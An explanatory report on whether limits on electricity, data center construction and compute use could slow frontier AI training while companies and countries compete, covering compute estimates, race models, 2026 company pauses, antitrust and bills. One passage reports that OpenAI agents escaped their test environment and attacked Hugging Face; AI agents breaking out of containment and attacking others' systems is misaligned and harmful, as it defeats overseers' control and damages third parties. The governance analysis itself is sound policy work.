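# Can AI training be slowed by limiting power and data centers while companies and states compete?

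## Why power and data centers affect the speed of AI training

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialized chips in data centers, the largest of which can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Data centers also need land, permits and, usually, a connection to the public grid. Some people who want AI to develop more slowly therefore propose limiting electricity, construction or the use of computing. Whether a government could impose such a limit while AI companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China, is mainly a political question, but the answer also depends a good deal on how AI training uses electricity and who owns the chips and data centers.

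### From the power plant to the finished model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training produces or improves a model by running a program that works through data and adjusts the numbers step by step until the model's predictions get better. For the language models behind chatbots, that data is a large share of the text on the internet. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Both need computing capacity, or compute, which covers the chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity they use.

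Engineers measure the computation in AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations like those done on a pocket calculator. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent frontier model, one about as capable as the best of its time, takes around 10²⁶ operations. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years.

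More compute has so far produced better models fairly reliably, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, can also improve models, even when the supply of chips isn't growing.

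The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute, because developers first run many experiments and train models that they never release. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. Later figures suggest a smaller share for the final run. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute, Ostrovsky reports. A limit on compute would therefore affect the research behind a model as well as its final training run.

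Electricity for AI training comes from power plants, which in the United States often burn natural gas. To draw that power from the public grid, a large site needs a connection, which requires both approval and equipment. A substation next to the buildings lowers the voltage. Companies that cannot get a connection soon enough generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. Some use both sources. For example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas plant and join the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Developers of the largest planned campuses in Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) intend to build and operate energy systems entirely off the grid.

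The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A current rack holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid across metal plates on the chips and release the heat through large cooling units outdoors.

### What one gigawatt can train

A hypothetical site filled with NVIDIA's GB300 chips shows how much training a given amount of power makes possible. Its total power supply is 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about what Seattle uses on average.

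Each chip draws up to 1,400 watts, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, but the site must supply much more. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak load. The product is 2.44, so about 40% of the site's power reaches the chips. SemiAnalysis lists each chip's speed as 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, the number format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. NVIDIA's specification of 720 × 10¹⁵ for a rack of 72 chips gives the same speed per chip when halved to exclude a shortcut that training does not normally use.

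- Chips: 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (1,400 watts × 2.44) ≈ 290,000
- Peak speed: 290,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.45 × 10²¹ operations per second
- 100 days at peak (8.64 million seconds): ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁸ operations

No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data from one another and hardware fails. If we assume the run achieves a third of it, the site performs about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is roughly eight times the total for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 in July 2025. On the same assumption, the owner of such a site loses enough computation for about two and a half Grok 4 runs with each month of delay in powering it up.

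The chip count is the least certain number here. SemiAnalysis puts "all-in" power at 2.12 kilowatts per chip, which would fit some 470,000 chips into the same gigawatt. A different calculation supports the general scale. The example site has about 730,000 H100-equivalents, a common measure of how many of NVIDIA's older H100 chips would match a site's peak speed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 some 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Fairwater was then about half the size of the example site, which could therefore repeat the training about 140 times in the same period.

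### How large the sites are, and who owns them

Two sites already have more than 1 GW of computing equipment, not counting cooling and other overheads. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November 2026 and the users Epoch AI listed in June.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power of computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
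| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates also go out of date quickly. The November 6 ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still had New Carlisle in first place and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. It also projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

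Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate is based on ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. It expected no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slightly slower growth from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling every nine months.

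Power has grown more slowly than compute. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The gap between the two growth rates is roughly 40% a year, which matches the yearly gain in the energy efficiency of AI chips in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Capping a site's power does not freeze its compute, because the owner can keep replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

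Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. However, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, while Google and Meta use much of theirs to rank posts and advertisements or, in Google's case, to serve outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. A rule aimed at data centers in general would therefore also restrict a lot of computing unrelated to frontier models.

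### Why the sites attract people who want to slow AI

Gigawatt data centers are an appealing place to limit AI training mainly because, unlike software, they are hard to copy and easy to see.

The 99 data center sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, though the uncertainty is wide (30% to 79%). Their combined capacity is 20.4 GW including overheads, compared with a peak demand of 11 GW for New York City. The rest of the compute is partly in smaller sites that are harder to find. Still, a regulator who could reach about a hundred sites would cover a large part of the capacity that matters for frontier training.

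Data centers are also easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find them in satellite images by looking for rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The images show much less about what happens inside, and outsiders often cannot tell which company is using a site or for what.

Builders also need approvals that officials could delay or refuse. In the United States, a project typically needs building, water and air-quality permits, the last because even backup diesel generators pollute when they run. Most projects also need a utility to approve a grid connection, and a refusal could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Withholding approval would probably slow companies more than raising the price of power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a site at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes to servers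 and networks. A modest electricity tax would change little because, as Ostrovsky points out, a company prepared to pay for the chips can usually pay for the power.

Developers can get around some of these limits, though. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. Developers can also build far from their customers, because a language model takes far longer to compute an answer than the answer takes to cross the globe. A developer turned down in one state can serve the same customers from another.

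### Slowing, pausing and moratoriums

People who call for restraint often use "pacing", "slowing", "pausing" and "moratorium" interchangeably. Pacing is the broad term for deliberately moderating how fast more capable models are developed. Slowing is the milder form, in which development continues at a lower rate, for instance because a developer gets less new compute each year than it planned for. Pausing means that one developer, or all of them, stops training more capable models for a time. A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity, not necessarily training, for a set period or until a condition is met.

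A moratorium on building data centers stops construction but leaves every finished site running, so it would not pause AI training. The 1-GW site in the example would still perform its 4 × 10²⁷ operations every 100 days. The moratorium might slow AI later, when the unbuilt sites would have opened.

A limit on power or data centers can fail in several ways, which four tests distinguish. All four test political feasibility in a broad sense, because a law that passes but has no effect doesn't achieve what its supporters wanted.

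1. Can a government enact the limit? Somebody with legal authority over power, land or chips has to want it enough to overrule the companies and any officials who welcome the investment.

2. Will it last long enough to matter? The sites that Epoch AI has followed took or will take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A halt of a few months on new permits barely touches the compute that comes online in the following year, and a later government can repeal a longer one.

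3. Does it slow frontier development itself? A limit may land on cloud storage, advertising systems or inference and leave training alone. A developer that is short of power can also take compute away from its customers and give it to its researchers.

4. Can rivals undo it? If one company or country holds back while another builds, the frontier may move almost as fast as before, with a different leader. The same holds when the restrained company simply builds elsewhere. A common rule, one that binds every competing developer at once, would deal with much of this problem, but it is also much harder to enact.

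## Why competing AI companies do not slow down alone

An AI company that thinks development is moving too fast could slow its own work without waiting for a law. But it alone would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, while its rivals would share the benefit of lower risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, follows Amanda Askell and colleagues in calling this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

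How hard the problem is to solve depends on what a company would do if it were sure its rivals were slowing down.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The tables rank the four outcomes for each company from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), listing A's ranking first. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company most wants to race while the other slows.

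| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

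In the second version, a stag hunt, each company fears catastrophe enough that it would rather slow down with the others than win alone. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. Both may still race just because neither is sure the other will slow. If we treat the rankings as actual amounts and call *p* the probability that B slows, A can expect 1 + 3*p* from slowing and 2 + *p* from racing, so it slows only if it is more than 50% sure that B will. If being left behind were worth −4 instead of 1, A would have to be about 86% sure.

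Letting the companies check on each other may be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while its rival slows, so the checks need to come with penalties.

Whether AI companies would rather race or pause depends on how much they gain by winning and how much they fear a catastrophe. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, models both cases. In "Preemption", both sides race, while in "Trust", both would rather pause but fear being the only one to do so. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for any agreement.

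Public statements are poor evidence of which game the companies are in. A company gains in either game if its rivals slow down, so it has a reason to call for restraint whatever it plans to do itself. Racing today is also poor evidence, because companies that don't trust each other would race in either game. The best evidence would be what a company does once it can confirm that its rivals have stopped. Stopping too, without any threat of a penalty, would suggest a stag hunt, while carrying on or cheating where inspectors couldn't look would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Without such a test, internal documents could help, for example by showing how much managers value a three-month lead and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

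Even if only one company prefers to race whatever the others do, the rest cannot count on it to slow down, so they have reason to race as well.

### Gan's model of three racing companies

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman released *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of a race to build AI. It showed how the value of being first can weaken a team's incentive to be safe, and that enmity between teams can increase the danger.

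*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives a more detailed model. Three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on research that makes its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

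Each company tries to maximize

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total danger from all three companies over the takeoff period, and e^(−H) is the probability of no catastrophe. T is the number of months the company takes to arrive, and r is a discount of 0.25% a month for waiting. Π is the prize, p is the company's probability of winning it, and B is what the company is worth without it. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.

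A racing company that delays by a month loses 2.75%, of which 0.25% is the discount and 2.5% comes from worse odds of winning the prize. The delay also reduces the danger by giving safety research another month to make progress. But a company that waits alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together, so it accepts the delay only if a month's wait by everyone would lower H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. In Gan's notation this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount (0.0025), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5).

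If a common rule makes all three companies wait together, no company's odds change and only the discount matters. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers H by 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower than for a company that waits alone.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
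| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, no advantage in arriving first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule nearly bans capability research, leaving it only 0.06% of compute. The takeoff period still ends after 69 months because the companies' total compute keeps growing.

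One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, 27% of the reduction under a common rule. Gan finds that the race would also slow to the common-rule pace if every company published its findings at once, because no company could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

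Several of these numbers are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had chosen them by judgment. Gan then assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and fitted the effect of a head start so that companies in the model would choose that share. The prize's share of the stakes and the six-month doubling time for compute are also assumptions. The model therefore shows that a common rule would stretch an 18-month race to 69 months under these assumptions, but it cannot show that a race would take 18 months.

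The comparison is sensitive to the level of danger. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, a racing company's threshold for accepting delay falls from 33 times that of a common rule to about 7 times. Below about 12%, the fit fails because no effect of a head start makes the companies choose 50%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates below that, at 5% to 10%. At such low probabilities, the discount and the companies' disregard for the risk they impose on others are enough to push them past 50%, so the failed fit doesn't mean that they would slow down. The fit also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months. In that case, the companies race as hard as the model allows if the effect of a head start keeps its original value.

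A more basic assumption is that delay makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from an extra month, slowing down would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and neither racing companies nor anyone setting a common rule would choose it.

Gan's model also leaves out a good deal. It has no foreign rivals. Each company picks one research share and keeps it, even if a rival pulls ahead. Companies gain nothing from serving customers, though real companies need that revenue to pay for chips. If all the companies slowed to the common-rule pace, each would gain by speeding up again, so they are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. This result follows from the payoffs Gan chose and is not evidence of what real companies want.

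### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's best-known pause followed an accident in July, when about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

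A pause of this kind is weak evidence that a company would give up its lead to slow the race. A developer whose agents attack other people's computers risks lawsuits and angry customers, so stopping to fix the fault can be in its interest even if no rival slows down.

Anthropic has linked its promises more openly to what its rivals do. In February it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

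The June statement is what a company in a stag hunt would say, but it requires nothing of the company unless the others agree. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. There is some precedent for this pessimism. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking all AI developers to pause training for six months, and none did.

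Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in the autumn. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for mandatory safety tests and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, but not for slower development. By September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly existing safeguards could fail. His plan had three steps:

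1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek wider coordination, including with China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same and wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported. Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then still compete to develop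 those capabilities internally.

Even the first step has proved difficult. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The second step would need a measure of progress that rivals accept. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and proposed that the industry use this measure for pacing.

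On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan models what better safety work might achieve on its own by raising the share of compute each company uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by racing harder, putting all of the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. The size of this effect depends on Gan's assumptions, but the accord doesn't reduce what a company gains by arriving first.

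The nearest thing to a pause for its own sake was Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Small-scale research continued. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

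On Gan's fitted numbers, a company that falls six weeks behind two equal rivals reduces its chance of winning the prize modestly, from 33% to about 31%. This is only a rough guide, since Gan's takeoff period begins with AI more capable than today's. Anthropic has described larger losses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

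Outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough to go ahead. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Those Google releases are weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, because Amodei didn't publicize the delay until November 30.

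In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Companies that trusted each other enough to slow down together would still have a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without considering their purpose. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing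 and releasing products.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies design it. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as an example. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other companies, which pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement might be more reliable, but a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

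Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety is not a reliable defense in an antitrust case either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, class actions and triple damages.

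The mildest remedy is official guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that new guidelines could explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Guidance would not stop state attorneys general from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently, but Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial and raise the possibility of a new exemption from Congress. Amodei's September plan includes an antitrust waiver for companies that agree to limit how fast they progress.

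A law requiring every developer to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Felstead, writing in June, called this the cleanest solution but thought it the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November principles for legislation partly follow this approach. Under them, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could block training if a model failed to meet safety standards.

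The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would create a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. Both points give competitors and legislators a reason to distrust a limit designed by the leading company, though neither shows that slowing down is a bad idea.

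### A limit on power or construction as a common rule

A legal limit on electricity or data center construction would avoid several of these problems. It would bind every company within the government's reach, whether or not they trusted each other, and complying with it would not be collusion. Compliance would also be easier to check than a promise about research, because construction is visible in satellite images.

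But such a limit would work differently from the common rule in Gan's model, which caps the share of compute that each company spends on capability research and lets total compute keep growing. A limit on construction would slow the growth of total compute and leave each company free to divide up what it has. Arriving first would be as valuable as before, so companies would have a reason to shift chips from serving customers to research. The figure of 69 months therefore can't be used to estimate how far a limit on power would slow AI.

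The limit would also favor some companies over others, because a freeze on construction would cause longer delays for companies that still need to build than for those that have already built. In Gan's contest, only differences in arrival time affect the odds, so delaying every company by a year would leave their chances unchanged. But if the freeze gave one company a six-month head start over a rival, its odds against that rival would rise by more than half, based on Gan's fitted value.

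A freeze on new data centers would favor companies that already have capacity. SpaceXAI could keep training at Colossus 2, and Google and Meta could move chips from advertising to AI research, but a newcomer would have no chips to move. OpenAI and Anthropic, as renters, would depend on cloud companies that in some cases train competing models. A company with plenty of capacity might therefore accept or even support a freeze, while one about to build would have strong reason to oppose it. Including existing sites in the limit would reduce this advantage, but it would also give the companies with the most capacity a reason to oppose the limit.

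## Points at which a government could impose a limit

Before a company can train a model, it has to build a data center, power it and decide what the chips will compute. A government could impose a limit at any of these stages. In 2026, members of Congress introduced bills covering several of them. None has become law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

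### A ban on construction

The main federal proposal to stop construction is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would apply to a site, or a group of connected sites under common control, that meets either of these tests:

- The site develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
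- The site has a capacity of more than 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

A site smaller than 20 MW would also count if it runs AI models "at scale". Every frontier site would easily meet the physical test, since a current AI rack uses more than 100 kilowatts. A 20-MW site is far smaller than Colossus 2 but can still do serious training. Under the assumptions in the 1-GW example, it would hold about 5,900 chips and perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 80% of the 10²⁶ needed to train a recent frontier model.

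The bill would stop data center construction and upgrades from starting or continuing. It would therefore halt half-built sites as well as new projects, and would affect training sooner than a freeze on new permits. The rule on upgrades would probably keep owners from gaining compute by replacing old chips. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of the data center, so installing newer racks in an existing building would probably be an upgrade. Training could continue at finished sites on their existing chips.

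The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and that met these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

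None of these conditions concerns the speed of training. A company could submit every product for approval and still train more capable models for its own use. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

To keep companies from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The United States has no such laws, and few other countries are likely to qualify. American chip companies would then struggle to sell new AI chips, because customers could not install them in new sites at home or, in most cases, overseas. Foreign developers could still use the chips they already own, or buy chips that US export law does not cover.

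Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could enforce the moratorium with subpoenas and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fine for building in violation of the moratorium. It requires quarterly reports on each data center's energy use, water use, noise and wages, but not on what its chips compute.

The House version (H.R. 9442) would also stop construction and expansion, and restrict exports, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). States, counties and cities can also stop construction by withholding permits, but only on their own territory.

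### Refusing a connection to the grid

Officials could instead let a company build but deny it power from the public grid. In the United States, the local utility and the regional grid operator usually handle the request. State regulators set most of the rules, and the federal government regulates interstate transmission. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers who pay their share of the costs, so they can more easily delay a data center for lack of grid capacity than reject it for what it will compute.

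Refusing a grid connection has no effect on sites that already have one. For a new site, the effect depends on when the developer learns of the refusal. A developer that learns early may move the project to another state, while one that has already filled a building with chips loses compute for every month it waits.

A developer's main way around a refused grid connection is to generate power on site. If it runs its own gas turbines, it needs fuel and an air permit but not a utility's approval. To make its refusals effective, a government would also have to restrict on-site generation, for example through air permits or gas pipelines. The U.S. Senate moratorium bill would cover sites that generate their own power, because it applies based on a site's capacity or peak load, whatever the source of the electricity.

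### Cutting power to data centers in operation

Unlike a ban on construction or a refused connection, curtailment affects data centers that are already running. It is an order or contract under which a site cuts its power use for a time. Texas wrote rules for it in Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which it enacted in June 2025. The law is mainly about customers who need at least 75 MW at a single site on the grid that ERCOT, the operator for most of the state, runs. It provides for cuts in three ways:

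1. Large customers who connect after 2025 need equipment that lets their utility cut them off when ERCOT orders outages to keep the grid from collapsing.
2. When ERCOT has nearly run out of other options, it can have large customers with backup generators either switch to those generators or reduce their use.
3. ERCOT is to set up a program that pays large customers who volunteer to use less when it expects an emergency.

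Cutting power to data centers during a shortage protects the supply to everyone else, and the cuts end when the shortage does. A site that had to shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose less than 0.6% of its computation. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a long training run could resume from the latest copy. A site with enough backup generators might lose no computation.

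A regulator could not easily turn SB 6 into a cap on training. The law ties compulsory power cuts to grid emergencies, so a company could challenge an order issued when power was plentiful. Curtailment may even help the industry grow, since a utility can connect a large customer sooner if it can cut that customer off on the few days when power is short.

To cap training, a government would need a law limiting how much electricity a site could use on ordinary days, whether from the grid or its own turbines. The cap could take effect within days, and the government could lift it as quickly. But the developer would still decide which work to cut.

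### Why a limit on megawatts cannot tell training from inference

The same chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. An electricity meter measures only how much power the chips draw, so a government can't use it to tell whether they are training a model or whose questions they are answering.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 MW and divides it equally among final training runs, experiments and inference, as Epoch AI estimated for AI power as a whole in 2025. Training runs and experiments, which together make up research and development, then use about 667 MW, and inference uses about 333 MW. Suppose the government then orders the company to cut its use by 30%, to 700 MW.

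| | Research and development (MW) | Inference (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 667 | 333 |
| Company protects research | 667 | 33 |
| Company cuts both equally | 467 | 233 |
| Company protects inference | 367 | 333 |

The same order could reduce the company's research by 45%, by 30% or not at all. A developer can protect all of its research if the cut is no larger than the share of power it uses for inference. The second row implies turning away nine-tenths of customers' requests, which few companies would do because they need the revenue. But a company that fears losing its lead has good reason to cut inference more deeply than research.

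Looking inside a data center would only partly help a government distinguish training from serving customers, because training now includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. Developers also use existing models to write text for training new ones. In both cases, the chips do much the same work as when they answer customers, but the output is used for training.

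*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the number of operations in a training run instead of limits on power. To check compliance, governments would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. This requires far more access than reading a power meter or studying satellite images.

A power limit can still slow training by reducing a company's total compute. The amount available for making models more capable is

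total compute × share used for capability research

A government can restrain total computing capacity by limiting construction, grid connections and electricity. It needs rules about how companies use their chips to control the share of that capacity that goes to training.

### Rules on how companies use their compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that is the source of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model, proposed such rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. Frontier developers would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group offers these percentages as examples and would start with a safety share of about 5%, so that misusing all of it would do little harm.

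The 70% quota has to count only inference for outside customers, because companies also run inference for themselves. AI models now write much of the code at leading developers, so if the rule counted all inference, a company could meet its quota by running AI models that do its own research.

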